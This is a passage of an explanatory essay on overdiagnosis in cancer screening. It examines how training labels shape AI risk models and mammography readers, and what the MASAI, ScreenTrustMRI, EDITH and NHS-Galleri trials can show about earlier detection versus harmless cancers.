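The true gap between the two models' overdiagnosis rates could be smaller than the reported 32% and 61% suggest, because lead time may inflate the abnormal-mammogram model's figure more. That model may tend to select women with slow-growing tumours, many of which would still be progressive but have longer lead times. The paper also gives no confidence intervals for the two rates.

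The difference remains without the rollout years, when the estimates are about 30% and 53%. After adjustment for age, large tumours still fell by 66 per 100,000 more among the invasive-tumour model's high-risk women than among its low-risk women. For the abnormal-mammogram model, the extra fall disappears after this adjustment. Its apparent ability to identify women who would benefit may have come mostly from age, which a screening programme can use without a model.

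The study does not show exactly why the labels led to different results. False positives, an obvious difference between the labels, can't directly raise an overdiagnosis rate that counts only invasive tumours. Daysal and colleagues suggest that women prone to abnormal mammograms may also be prone to cancers that do not grow. This would fit both the two-term explanation and the 137 extra small tumours in that group, but the researchers observed no untreated tumours. Differences in testing are a less likely cause here than in the prostate example, because every woman in the training data had attended the same screening programme.

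The better label, invasive tumour, is still a screening result. An invasive tumour can be harmless, so the model trained on this label also learns the sum of a progressive and a harmless term, although the harmless term may be smaller. The label also counts interval cancers as negative, so the model may give too little weight to signs of the most dangerous tumours.

These models choose women for screening before anyone has a scan, so they don't help a doctor decide which tumours to treat. Their advantage is in the mix of tumours across a large group, and a high-risk woman with a harmless tumour still receives a cancer diagnosis. Excluding the lower-risk half from screening would avoid 46 overdiagnoses per 100,000 women a year by the study's estimate, but 18 more women would develop large tumours.

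### Does training on patient outcomes avoid overdiagnosis?

Pedersen, Verspoor and colleagues (2020) argue more broadly, in *Artificial intelligence for clinical decision support in neurology*, that tools trained on patient outcomes instead of diagnostic substitutes avoid overdiagnosis, because they predict what patients need to know. They offer no data for this, but it is plausible for some of their examples, such as whether a patient will have another seizure. A seizure is the harm the patient wants to avoid, and it may happen soon enough for a developer to record it. Treatment can still affect the label, since a patient whose drugs prevent seizures gets the same label as one who never needed them.

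In the Danish comparison, training on confirmed invasive tumours instead of suspicious images brought the label closer to harm and roughly halved estimated overdiagnosis among the women selected. But both labels were recorded outcomes of screening, so "train on outcomes" is too vague to guide a developer. The suspicious-image label, which led to more overdiagnosis, was also quicker and easier to collect. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), which tests cancer-prediction models on American health records, warns that identifying people at high risk does not necessarily benefit them, particularly when their cancers grow slowly.

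An even later label would exclude more harmless cancers. Shaastra's *Countering overdiagnosis* describes models built from the records of more than 11 million British women to predict who will both develop breast cancer and die of it within ten years. This label excludes women with harmless tumours, however many scans they have. It also excludes women who die of the disease in the eleventh year and, as in the prostate example, women whose dangerous tumours doctors found and cured.

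Denmark's records also allow an approach that Daysal's team did not try. Before 2007, most women in the study had no organised screening, and mammograms outside the programmes were rare. Nearly all the breast cancers diagnosed among these women must have been found through symptoms, so almost none were overdiagnosed. A developer could train a model on records from those years to predict symptomatic cancer in the absence of screening, which would come close to isolating the progressive term. The model would still not show whom early treatment would help, because some of these women had cancers that screening would have missed, and doctors cured others after symptoms appeared. The approach would also work only for models that use ordinary medical records, because a model that reads mammograms can't learn from women who never had one.

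## AI-supported mammography: more cancers found, and what two years can show

The Danish models selected people to screen and did not use mammograms. Programs that read mammograms usually learn from old images, which developers label "cancer" if a pathologist found cancer in the woman's tissue sample.

The label "not cancer" takes longer to establish, because a tumour can be missed on a mammogram read as normal. One British evaluation, listed in the clinical trial registry ISRCTN, counts a mammogram as negative only if the woman's next screen, at least 31 months later, is also negative. This avoids the error in the early neuroblastoma labels, but harmless cancers are still labelled "cancer" however long the developer waits.

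### Adamson and Welch's argument

In *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, Adamson and Welch (2019) argued that programs trained this way would increase overdiagnosis. Adewole Adamson is a dermatologist, and Gilbert Welch is the overdiagnosis researcher who criticized family history as a risk factor. They restated the argument a month later in a Miami Herald article, *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, after Google Health announced a program that identified breast cancers better than radiologists. Their argument has three premises.

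1. **Pathologists have no gold standard for early cancer.** Some abnormalities look like cancer under the microscope but will never cause symptoms or death. Pathologists who examine the same sample can also disagree about whether it is cancer, seldom over large, obvious tumours and much more often over tiny early ones.
2. **The program learns the pathologists' verdict.** Training rewards it for matching the label, so it inherits whatever is wrong with the label.
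3. **Machine reading widens detection.** A program can consistently find subtle abnormalities, which leads to more biopsies and more borderline tissue for pathologists to judge. Cancerworld's *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* adds that faster, cheaper reading may encourage doctors to order more scans.

The first premise combines two separate problems. Even if every pathologist agreed about every sample, the label would still include harmless cancers, as it did for the infants with neuroblastoma. The second premise is sound, and means that a program learns the sum of the progressive and harmless terms. The third is a prediction about how hospitals will use the programs. Even if it comes true, wider detection could do more good than harm, provided enough of the extra cancers are dangerous and treatable.

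Adamson and Welch propose changing the training label. A diverse panel of pathologists would examine each biopsy, and developers would sort the biopsies into three classes: unanimous cancer, unanimous non-cancer, and disagreement. A program could then warn a doctor that experts would probably disagree about a lesion. The patient might choose a less invasive treatment, and researchers could study what happens to people with disputed lesions.

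This would give patients information that a yes-or-no label leaves out. But disagreement about how a lesion looks is only indirect evidence of how it will behave. Pathologists can all agree that a lesion is cancer when it would never have caused harm, or disagree about one that would have killed. The size of the middle class also depends on the size of the panel. If each pathologist independently calls a certain kind of lesion cancer 90% of the time, a panel of three will disagree on about 27% of such lesions and a panel of ten on about 65%.

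Researchers would also have to check whether disputed lesions are less dangerous, which is hard if surgeons remove nearly all of them. Studies that monitor in-situ breast cancers without immediate surgery could provide better evidence.

### The MASAI trial

The third premise can be tested in a screening programme. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) enrolled 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned half to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, and half to screening with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

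In the AI group, a commercial program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check. The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* reports that the program's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 scans. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The trial therefore tested radiologists working with the program, and can't show how well the program would do alone.

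Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so finding more cancers did not increase false positives. Since Sweden invites women on a fixed schedule, the reduced workload did not lead to more mammograms within the MASAI trial. Adamson and Welch were right that detection would widen, but in MASAI it widened because radiologists found more cancers on the same number of scans.

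Finding more cancers is an ambiguous result because some may be harmless, so the researchers chose interval cancers, the ones diagnosed between screens, as their main measure. Most are diagnosed because the woman notices symptoms, so few can be harmless. They are typically more aggressive than cancers found by screening, and they appear within two years, whereas deaths take far longer.

If AI helps readers find dangerous tumours that they would otherwise miss, interval cancers should become rarer. Finding more harmless cancers should not change the number, because those tumours would never have caused symptoms. The rate of interval cancers is therefore a fairly clean test of whether a program finds progressive disease sooner, but it doesn't measure how many harmless cancers the program finds. It is also a surrogate endpoint, an early result used in place of deaths from breast cancer, and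 finding a woman's cancer a year earlier may not change whether she survives.

### Fewer interval cancers, within the range of chance

The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that a new method is not unacceptably worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The upper limit of 18% is just inside that margin, so the trial met its goal. The programme saved a great deal of radiologists' time, and a large loss of safety is unlikely. AusDoc's headline overstates the evidence. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11, and chance alone could shift that difference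 by about 26 in either direction. A trial would need about 1,900 interval cancers, or nearly 1.2 million women at the Swedish rate, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

The types of interval cancer are more encouraging.

| Interval cancers | AI-supported | Standard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 93 | −12% |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | −16% |
| Large (T2 or above) | 38 | 48 | −21% |
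| Aggressive subtypes (non-luminal A) | 43 | 59 | −27% |

T2 tumours are more than 2 centimetres across, the same cut-off the Danish study used. Luminal A is a slow-growing subtype with a good outlook, so "non-luminal A" covers the more aggressive subtypes. If every invasive cancer had a recorded subtype, subtracting the non-luminal A cancers from the invasive total leaves 32 luminal A cancers in the AI group and 30 in the standard group. The whole fall would then be in the aggressive subtypes, where a useful reader should make a difference.

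However, chance could explain all of these differences. Even for the aggressive subtypes, the observed gap was 16, and chance could produce a gap of about 20. The four rows are also not separate pieces of evidence, because a single large, aggressive tumour appears in all of them. Gommers and colleagues present the figures as descriptive.

### How harmless cancers raise sensitivity

The trial's clearest statistical result was for sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it (*p* = 0.031). In a screening trial, researchers calculate sensitivity from two counts:

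sensitivity = cancers found by screening / (cancers found by screening + interval cancers)

The published percentages and interval counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. The corresponding sensitivities are 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%.

When a radiologist finds a harmless cancer, it adds one to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which raises the result. If the radiologist overlooks it, it never counts as a miss, because it causes no symptoms and so never becomes an interval cancer.

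If a group of readers found the same 262 cancers as the standard group, plus 100 harmless ones, but found none of the 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would be 362 / 455, or 79.6%. That is almost as high as in the AI group, although no woman would be better off.

How much overdiagnosis contributed to MASAI's result depends on how many harmless cancers each group had. The table recalculates sensitivity under three invented assumptions.

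| Assumption | AI-supported | Standard | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published counts | 80.5% | 73.8% | 6.7 |
| Remove 40 harmless cancers from the AI group only | 78.4% | 73.8% | 4.6 |
| Remove all 76 extra cancers from the AI group | 76.2% | 73.8% | 2.4 |
| Remove 10% of screen-detected cancers from both groups | 78.8% | 71.7% | 7.1 |

Removing 40 harmless cancers from the AI group lowers its sensitivity to 298/380 (78.4%), against 262/355 (73.8%) in the standard group, and chance could then explain the gap. But the standard group must have had harmless cancers too. If both groups had the same proportion of them, removing them all would lower both sensitivities and slightly widen the gap. Overdiagnosis therefore exaggerates the advantage of AI only if the extra cancers it helped to find were harmless more often than the others.

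The formula works especially badly for in-situ cancers, which rarely cause symptoms. Subtracting invasive from total interval cancers leaves only seven in-situ ones in the AI group and four in the standard group. If AI-supported readers had found 60 in-situ cancers and standard readers 40, their sensitivities would have been 90% and 91%, so the group that found 50% more would have scored slightly lower. Gommers and colleagues report higher sensitivity with AI for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones. That is reassuring about invasive cancers, but AI may still have changed the number of in-situ diagnoses.

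### Are the 65 extra cancers early or harmless?

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer surfaced in the AI group over the next two years. Counting both kinds of diagnosis, the AI group had 420 cancers and the standard group had 355, a surplus of 65. Randomisation should have given the two groups nearly the same number of tumours. Chance could explain part of the surplus, since the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 120. The rest must be progressive cancers that would have surfaced more than two years after the screen, or harmless ones that would never have surfaced.

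Two years is much too early to use the excess-incidence estimator from the lung trials, as the American lung trial showed. At two years, it would give an overdiagnosis estimate of 65 / 338, or 19%. Even with longer follow-up, it could measure only the overdiagnosis that AI adds to ordinary screening, because the comparison group also had mammograms.

The small fall in interval cancers is weak evidence about how many of the extra cancers were harmless. Suppose all 76 extra cancers were progressive and would have caused symptoms after an average of three years, with the exponential pattern used for lung cancer. About 37 of them would have caused symptoms within two years, so the AI group should have had about 37 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. A longer average lead time or a large share of harmless cancers would explain the shortfall. Chance could also explain it, though a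 true difference of 37 is at the edge of the range compatible with the data.

In the trial's interim report, AI-supported screening had found 60 in-situ cancers, compared with 38 for standard screening. This increase of more than half is the best reason to expect some added overdiagnosis. But some in-situ cancers progress, and finding those early may spare a woman more extensive treatment.

Lund University reports that most of the extra cancers in the trial were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the additional cancers as clinically relevant. An invasive cancer is more likely to progress than an in-situ one, but an overdiagnosed cancer can also be a small invasive tumour that has not spread. The lower number of large and aggressive interval cancers is better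 evidence that AI found dangerous disease, but it is statistically weak.

Later screening rounds could settle much of this, as longer follow-up did in the American lung trial. If the 65 cancers were early diagnoses, the standard group's total should catch up, but it should not if they were harmless cancers that ordinary readers would never notice.

This works only if the standard group continues without AI. Suppose 40 of the extra cancers were harmless. If the standard group has AI-supported screening at the next round, readers will find about 40 similar harmless cancers there too. The surplus will then disappear, as it would if every extra cancer had been an early diagnosis, so overdiagnosis will look like lead time. This is a real risk in Sweden, where many regions have already begun to use AI in screening. The registry lists MASAI as complete, and all participants had finished two years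 of follow-up by December 2025.

Even an ideal comparison would miss some overdiagnosis. Readers working without AI might find some of the same harmless cancers two or four years later, and these would then no longer be part of the surplus, even though the women never needed a diagnosis. To count them, researchers would need a group that had no screening.

### ScreenTrustMRI: a scan for women with normal mammograms

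Adamson and Welch's worry that AI would lead to more scans applies better to a second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, in which a program selected women for an MRI scan after radiologists had read their mammograms as normal. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, reports that the program analysed the mammograms of 59,810 women and classed 4,555 (7.6%) as high risk. Of the high-risk women, 1,315 joined the randomised part of the study.

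The program combines three models. One estimates how easily the breast tissue could hide a tumour, another the woman's underlying risk, and a third whether the image contains signs of cancer. Karolinska University Hospital's *Using AI to Select Women for Supplemental MRI in Breast Cancer Screening*, the trial's registry entry, describes the aim as finding women whose diagnosis was most likely to be delayed. Targeting these women comes closer to finding progressive disease than targeting the usual label, confirmed cancer.

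The researchers also multiplied each score by (110 − age) / 70, which leaves a 40-year-old's score unchanged and roughly halves a 74-year-old's. They wanted similar proportions of younger and older women to have MRI, but the adjustment probably also reduces overdiagnosis, which tends to rise with age.

Strand (2026), in *Forskningsrapport*, reports the results of the first scans. The researchers assigned 663 women to MRI and 652 to ordinary screening. Of the women assigned to MRI, 559 had the scan, which found cancer in 36. That is 64 per 1,000 scans, almost four times the rate in DENSE, an earlier Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. False alarms were more common than in MASAI. Radiologists flagged 95 of the 559 scans, and 35 women had a biopsy that found no cancer.

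*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports rates of "early detection failure" after 27 months, long enough to include the next routine mammogram. A failure was an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 millimetres, or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. The rate was 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI (about three women) and 26.1 per 1,000 without it (about 17 women). Among women the program had classed as low risk, the rate was just under 3 per 1,000.

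This is much stronger evidence of earlier detection than MASAI provides. Most of the difference came from interval cancers, which fell by 19.4 per 1,000, or about 13 women. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The program identified women whose cancers mammography was missing, and many of those cancers would have surfaced within about two years.

According to the registry entry, however, the endpoint excludes any cancer found at the first mammogram or the first MRI, whatever its size. A quarter of the invasive cancers that MRI found measured about 17 millimetres or more, and three had spread to the lymph nodes. If the nine or so cancers above the size limit had counted, the MRI group would have had about 12 failures against 17, a difference that chance could easily explain.

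Leaving these cancers out is reasonable because, without MRI, doctors would have found them later, when they might have been larger. But the rule means that a cancer found by the first MRI can never count against MRI, even if the scan came too late to change the outcome. The fall in interval cancers is a better guide to the benefit than the combined figure.

Women's behaviour may also have affected the number of interval cancers. Those in the comparison group probably knew from the invitation that a program had rated them high risk, and some may have sought an extra examination. Any cancer it found would count as an interval cancer. This could not happen in MASAI because the women did not know which group they were in.

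The endpoint does not measure overdiagnosis. MRI found 36 cancers, and the group had about 14 fewer failures. The other 22 or so cancers might have been small tumours that the next mammogram would have caught, progressive tumours that would have surfaced later, or harmless ones. Only five of the 36 were purely in situ. Strand describes most of the tumours as clinically relevant because they were invasive, but invasiveness does not establish how they would have behaved. Of the cancers surgeons removed, only five were of the highest grade and 27 were of the middle grade.

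Strand's team compared the 36 cancers with the number it expected without MRI. The 559 women represented the riskiest 6.9% of about 8,100 women. At normal Swedish rates, that larger group would have 16 interval cancers and 41 cancers at the next screen. The team concluded that MRI on a small minority could find 63% of these 57 cancers in advance. This calculation assumes that all 36 would have appeared by the next screen, and therefore that none were overdiagnosed.

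The trial's comparison group makes it possible to check whether the first MRI only brought diagnoses forward by up to two years. If it did, both groups should have about the same total number of cancers after the next mammogram. A surplus in the MRI group would again include both harmless cancers and cancers found more than two years early. The surplus would probably be large at first, because this was the first MRI for most of the women and would pick up slow-growing tumours that had accumulated.

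Other MRI studies give reason for caution. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes a study in which MRI found more early-stage cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancer. *Comparison of supplemental breast cancer imaging techniques* (2025), a trial of extra scans for women with dense breasts, concludes that such scans could lead to earlier detection and states that it does not estimate overdiagnosis. The Karolinska researchers say they need longer follow-up to learn whether their method affects deaths.

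### What England's EDITH trial will measure

England has started a much larger trial of AI for reading mammograms. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that recruitment had begun.

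ISRCTN's registry entry *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes a trial that compares three ways of reading mammograms. Two people read each one, as they do now, or AI replaces one of the two readers, or AI sorts the images to decide how people read them. About 30 screening centres will use all three methods. The trial randomises whole clinic days, so all women who attend on the same day have their mammograms read the same way. A person will still read every image, and people will settle disagreements.

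The University of Warwick, which is running the trial, says the two primary outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests. The researchers will also compare costs. These outcomes will show whether AI can save staff time without causing more false alarms, but they can't show whether any extra cancers are worth finding, because a harmless cancer raises the detection rate as much as a lethal one.

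The follow-up could be more informative than the primary outcomes. The researchers will use screening and cancer registry records to follow women for four more years. England normally screens women every three years, so this period covers the interval cancers and, for most women, the next screening round. If each method is used for about 220,000 women, and three in every 1,000 have an interval cancer before the next screen, a comparison of one AI method with standard reading would include about 1,300 interval cancers. That would give a good chance of detecting a reduction of about 15%, which MASAI was too small to detect reliably.

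EDITH is also large enough to show whether a surplus of cancers lasts. A surplus the size of MASAI's would be about 270 cancers among 220,000 women. If doctors diagnose about 15 cancers per 1,000 women over the whole period, chance would move the difference by about 160 in either direction, so the surplus would be detectable. If the surplus shrank towards zero after the next screen, most of the extra cancers would have been early diagnoses.

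That interpretation depends on what happens at the next screen. The detection results will be ready years before the follow-up ends, and good results will put pressure on the NHS to use AI everywhere. Women who first had standard reading would then have AI-supported reading three years later, and the surplus would shrink even if many of the extra cancers were harmless. The researchers could avoid this by keeping some clinics on standard reading for another round. Four years of follow-up will still be too short to show a difference in deaths. Because every woman in the trial has a mammogram, EDITH also will not measure how much overdiagnosis mammography itself causes.

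## A multi-cancer blood test: can cancer stage stand in for death?

The mammography trials counted interval cancers because deaths take too long to accumulate. A British trial of a blood test called Galleri counted late-stage cancers for the same reason. These are stage 3 cancers, which have grown into neighbouring tissue, and stage 4 cancers, which have spread to distant parts of the body. In *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*, Etzioni, Gogebakan and colleagues call the choice unprecedented for a screening trial. Whether it was a good choice depends on how closely a fall in late-stage cancer predicts a fall in deaths.

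### How the test works

Dying cells, including those in tumours, release fragments of DNA into the blood. DNA carries small chemical tags called methyl groups, which help switch genes off. McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* explains that cancer changes the pattern of these tags (the methylation pattern), and that the pattern also gives clues to the organ the DNA came from. The laboratory reads the tags in more than 100,000 regions of DNA, according to *Current Challenges of Methylation-Based Liquid Biopsies in Cancer Diagnostics*. A classifier then reports whether the blood contains a cancer signal and, if so, where the cancer probably is.

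The test's American maker, GRAIL, trained the classifier on blood from people with and without diagnosed cancer. The training labels didn't distinguish harmless cancers from progressive ones. But the test might still detect dangerous cancers more easily, because a fast-growing tumour has more dying cells and so tends to shed more DNA into the blood than a slow-growing one. Supporters therefore argue that the test mostly finds aggressive cancers.

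The British trial gives this some support. GRAIL (2026) reports that the test detected 30.7% of all cancers diagnosed within a year of a blood sample, but 54.7% of those belonging to 12 deadly types, including lung, pancreatic and ovarian cancer. The 12 do not include breast or prostate cancer, for which researchers have documented a good deal of overdiagnosis.

It is harder to tell whether the test is more likely to detect the dangerous tumours within each type. Advanced tumours also shed more DNA than early ones, so a test that mainly detects large tumours could appear to be better at detecting aggressive ones. According to McGill's article, 68% of the cancers Galleri detected in the trial were at stages 1 to 3, so nearly a third had already reached stage 4. A test that misses slow tumours would reduce overdiagnosis, but few people would benefit if it found fast ones only after they had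 spread.

### What a surrogate endpoint must do

People with stage 4 cancer die of it far more often than people with stage 1, but that alone doesn't make stage a good surrogate endpoint for death. Screening might change the stage at which doctors find a cancer without changing when the patient dies of it.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition. Once we know someone's result on the surrogate, knowing whether they had the treatment (here, screening) should tell us nothing more about their risk of the outcome that matters. In symbols:

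P(*D* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*D* | *S*)

Here *D* is death from cancer, *S* is the stage at diagnosis (or no diagnosis), and *Z* is whether the person was in the screened group. Screening must also affect *S*, and *S* must be related to *D*. If all these conditions hold, any effect of screening on deaths passes through stage, and researchers can use the change in stages to calculate how many deaths screening averted.

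Suppose that without screening, a group would have 100 late-stage cancers, which would kill 70 of the patients, and 100 early-stage cancers, which would kill 10. Screening finds 20 of the cancers that would have been late-stage while they are still early.

| | No screening | Screening, condition holds | Screening, condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-stage cancers | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Early-stage cancers | 100 | 120 | 120 |
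| Deaths, late-stage | 70 | 56 | 56 |
| Deaths, early-stage | 10 | 12 | 24 |
| All cancer deaths | 80 | 68 | 80 |

In the last column, the 20 cancers that screening caught early had already spread in amounts too small for a scan to show, so 14 of the 20 patients die, as they would have without screening. Late-stage cancers fall by 20%, but deaths don't fall. The condition fails because 10% of patients diagnosed at an early stage die in the unscreened group, compared with 20% in the screened group.

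*Evaluating multi-cancer early detection tests* warns that such hidden spread could make the Galleri trial's results misleading. It proposes "recurrence-updated stage" as the outcome, so that the count would reflect cancers that come back after an early-stage diagnosis. *Cancer Screening metrics* (2024), from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, adds that if treatment can cure a cancer even at a late stage, finding it earlier may allow gentler treatment but won't prevent a death.

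A large British trial of ovarian cancer screening had results close to the example in the table. Among women offered a yearly blood test, with ultrasound if the result looked suspicious, stage 4 cancers were about a quarter less common than among unscreened women, and stages 3 and 4 together were about 10% less common. Ovarian cancer still killed about 0.6% of the women in each group.

### Stage and death in 41 earlier trials

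Prentice's condition is hard to check directly, so researchers often ask whether trials with a larger effect on the surrogate also had a larger effect on deaths. IARC's researchers did this for 41 randomised screening trials, calculating the percentage reductions in stage 3 and 4 cancers and in deaths from the targeted cancer for each trial. The last column of the table shows how much larger the reduction in deaths tended to be when the reduction in late-stage cancer was 10 percentage points larger.

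| Cancer | Trials | Correlation (95% interval) | Extra reduction in deaths (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian | 4 | 0.99 (0.51 to 1.00) | 11.5 |
| Lung | 12 | 0.92 (0.72 to 0.98) | 7.5 |
| Breast | 6 | 0.70 (−0.26 to 0.96) | 2.8 |
| Colorectal | 11 | 0.39 (−0.27 to 0.80) | 4.0 |
| Prostate | 4 | −0.69 (−0.99 to 0.81) | −35.8 |

Lung cancer has the most convincing result, with 12 trials and a narrow interval. Breast screening reduced late-stage cancer by much more than it reduced deaths. The prostate result would mean that trials that prevented more late-stage cancer prevented fewer deaths, which makes little medical sense. It is best treated as noise, since it comes from four trials and both advanced cancers and deaths fell in the large European trial. The colorectal interval is also wide enough to include a fairly strong relationship. The meta-analysis therefore shows that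 late-stage cancer is a good guide to deaths in lung screening, but its value for colorectal and prostate screening remains largely unknown.

Testing for many cancers at once makes the problem worse. IARC concludes that we can't infer a multi-cancer test's effect on deaths from its effect on late-stage cancer, because the relationship between the two may differ for each cancer. A 10% fall in late-stage disease would suggest a larger fall in deaths if it came mainly from lung cancer than if it came mainly from breast cancer.

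Before the British results came out, Etzioni's team used English cancer records to simulate a trial with 70,000 people in each group and a blood test each year for three years. Late-stage cancers fell by 6% to 23% over three years, depending on how well the test detected early cancers and how long they stayed detectable. Cancer deaths fell by only 6% to 9% over five years. An almost fourfold difference in the reduction of late-stage cancers therefore made little difference to deaths. Colorectal cancer contributed most to the fall in late-stage disease, while lung cancer contributed most to the fall in deaths.

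GRAIL, which makes the test, takes a more favourable view of the surrogate. Its *Strong association between reduction of late-stage cancers and reduction of cancer-specific mortality* (2024), published seven weeks after IARC's study, also compared randomised screening trials across several cancers. The two conclusions are at least partly compatible. Across all cancers together, trials that prevent more late-stage disease may well prevent more deaths, even though the number of deaths prevented varies greatly from one cancer to another. Predicting Galleri's effect on deaths requires knowing that number for each type of cancer the test finds.

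### The NHS-Galleri trial

The NHS-Galleri trial team invited about 1.5 million people aged 50 to 77 in England and enrolled about 142,000. *Cell-Free DNA–Based Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test in an Asymptomatic Screening Population (NHS-Galleri)* describes the design. Everyone gave blood at the start and after 12 and 24 months. The laboratory tested the samples of a randomly chosen half and stored the rest. Participants did not learn which group they were in unless the test found a cancer signal, which the NHS then investigated. Both groups kept their usual NHS screening. GRAIL sponsored and paid for the trial, according to ISRCTN's *Does screening with the Galleri test in the NHS reduce the likelihood* (2021), and an independent academic group ran it.

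The trial's main goal was to reduce the combined number of stage 3 and stage 4 diagnoses in the 12 deadly cancers. In February 2026 GRAIL announced that the trial had missed this goal, and the full results followed in May. A commentary by the oncologist Gilberto Lopes gives the counts as 706 late-stage cancers in the tested group and 688 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates was 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.14.

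The researchers had hoped for a 20% reduction in late-stage cancers (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Grail multicancer early detection test*). The interval runs from 8% fewer to 14% more, so a reduction of that size is very unlikely over the period the trial covered. The interval is compatible only with the least favourable results in Etzioni's simulation.

### Four figures for stage 4

Stage 4 cancers, counted alone, did become less common in the tested group. Reports of the same trial give the reduction as 14%, "over 20%", 22% or 26%.

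| Reported reduction in stage 4 | Cancers counted | Screening rounds | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 12 deadly types | All three | 26% fewer to 0.2% fewer |
| 9% | 12 deadly types | First | 29% fewer to 18% more |
| 22% | 12 deadly types | Second | 43% fewer to 6% more |
| 26% | 12 deadly types | Third | 43% fewer to 5% fewer |
| "Over 20%" | All cancers that have stages | Second and third | — |

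The larger figures leave out the first round. GRAIL argues that the later rounds are closer to what an established yearly programme would achieve, because the first test also finds the cancers that have accumulated. That is reasonable, since a first test can't prevent a stage 4 cancer that already exists. But the analysis the researchers planned in advance covers all three rounds and shows a 14% reduction. In the University of Exeter's *Screening with a multi-cancer blood test reduced the most advanced cancers*, Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, says the planned measure showed a reduction of more than 20%, which is true only of the later rounds.

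The 14% is also lower than the average of the three rounds, which is about 19% when each round is weighted by its precision. The overall figure must therefore include some cancers that the round-by-round figures leave out, perhaps in people who missed a blood test.

Sources disagree about whether the 14% fall is statistically significant. GRAIL calls the stage 4 results "nominally" significant, and the interval just excludes zero. Levin-Scherz, summarising the paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, says the fall did not reach significance, possibly because researchers commonly stop formal testing once the main goal fails. Checking many other measures makes it likely that one will look good by chance.

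Lopes sees the improvement from 9% to 26% as a real effect getting stronger. That may be right, but the intervals for the first and third rounds are so wide that chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

### Where the extra stage 3 cancers came from

The width of the published intervals implies that the tested group had roughly 55 fewer stage 4 cancers than the control group. Since its combined total of stage 3 and 4 cancers was 18 higher, it must have had about 73 more stage 3 cancers.

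Harpal Kumar, GRAIL's chief scientific officer, offers two explanations. The first is that some cancers that would have reached stage 4 were found at stage 3 instead. This kind of stage shift, the movement of diagnoses to earlier stages, cannot change the combined total for stages 3 and 4, but it could still help patients. GRAIL cites English five-year survival of 64.2% for stage 3 colorectal cancer and 11.0% for stage 4, although lead time exaggerates such gaps. The second explanation is that the test found some stage 3 cancers earlier, while similar cancers in the control group were still undiagnosed when the count ended.

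Both explanations fit the changes from round to round. Combined stage 3 and 4 diagnoses were 19% more common in the tested group in the first round, then 5% less common in the second and 12% less common in the third. Chance would produce a change that large between the first and third rounds only about 3% of the time. Lopes finds the company's account plausible but says nobody can check it without the underlying data. Detailed results by cancer type would help by showing whether the missing stage 4 cancers and the extra stage 3 cancers were of the same types.

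The total number of cancers is a separate check on whether the test finds disease that matters. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports the counts for all cancer types.

| | Tested group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by any screening test | 1,173 | 290 | +883 |
| Found in other ways | 2,464 | 3,110 | −646 |
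| All cancers | 3,637 | 3,400 | +237 |

The widely quoted fourfold increase in cancers found by screening comes from the first row, but finding harmless cancers would also raise that figure. The second row is more informative. For every 100 extra cancers found by screening, 73 fewer were found in other ways, mostly through symptoms. In the MASAI mammography trial, 76 extra cancers found at the screen led to only 11 fewer cancers over the next two years. The trials differ in length and number of screens, but Galleri seems to find mainly cancers that would soon have been found anyway. This supports the claim about aggressive cancers better than the test's sensitivity does.

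The remaining 237 (95% interval about 73 to 401) could be early diagnoses or harmless cancers, and some could be due to chance. As in the lung trials, excess incidence so soon after screening doesn't give a firm estimate of overdiagnosis.

Short lead times also have a drawback. If most of these cancers would have been diagnosed within two or three years anyway, the test gave doctors only that much extra time to treat them. That may be enough to cure some bowel cancers, but it may help very little against a pancreatic cancer that has already spread microscopically.

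### Two readings of the result

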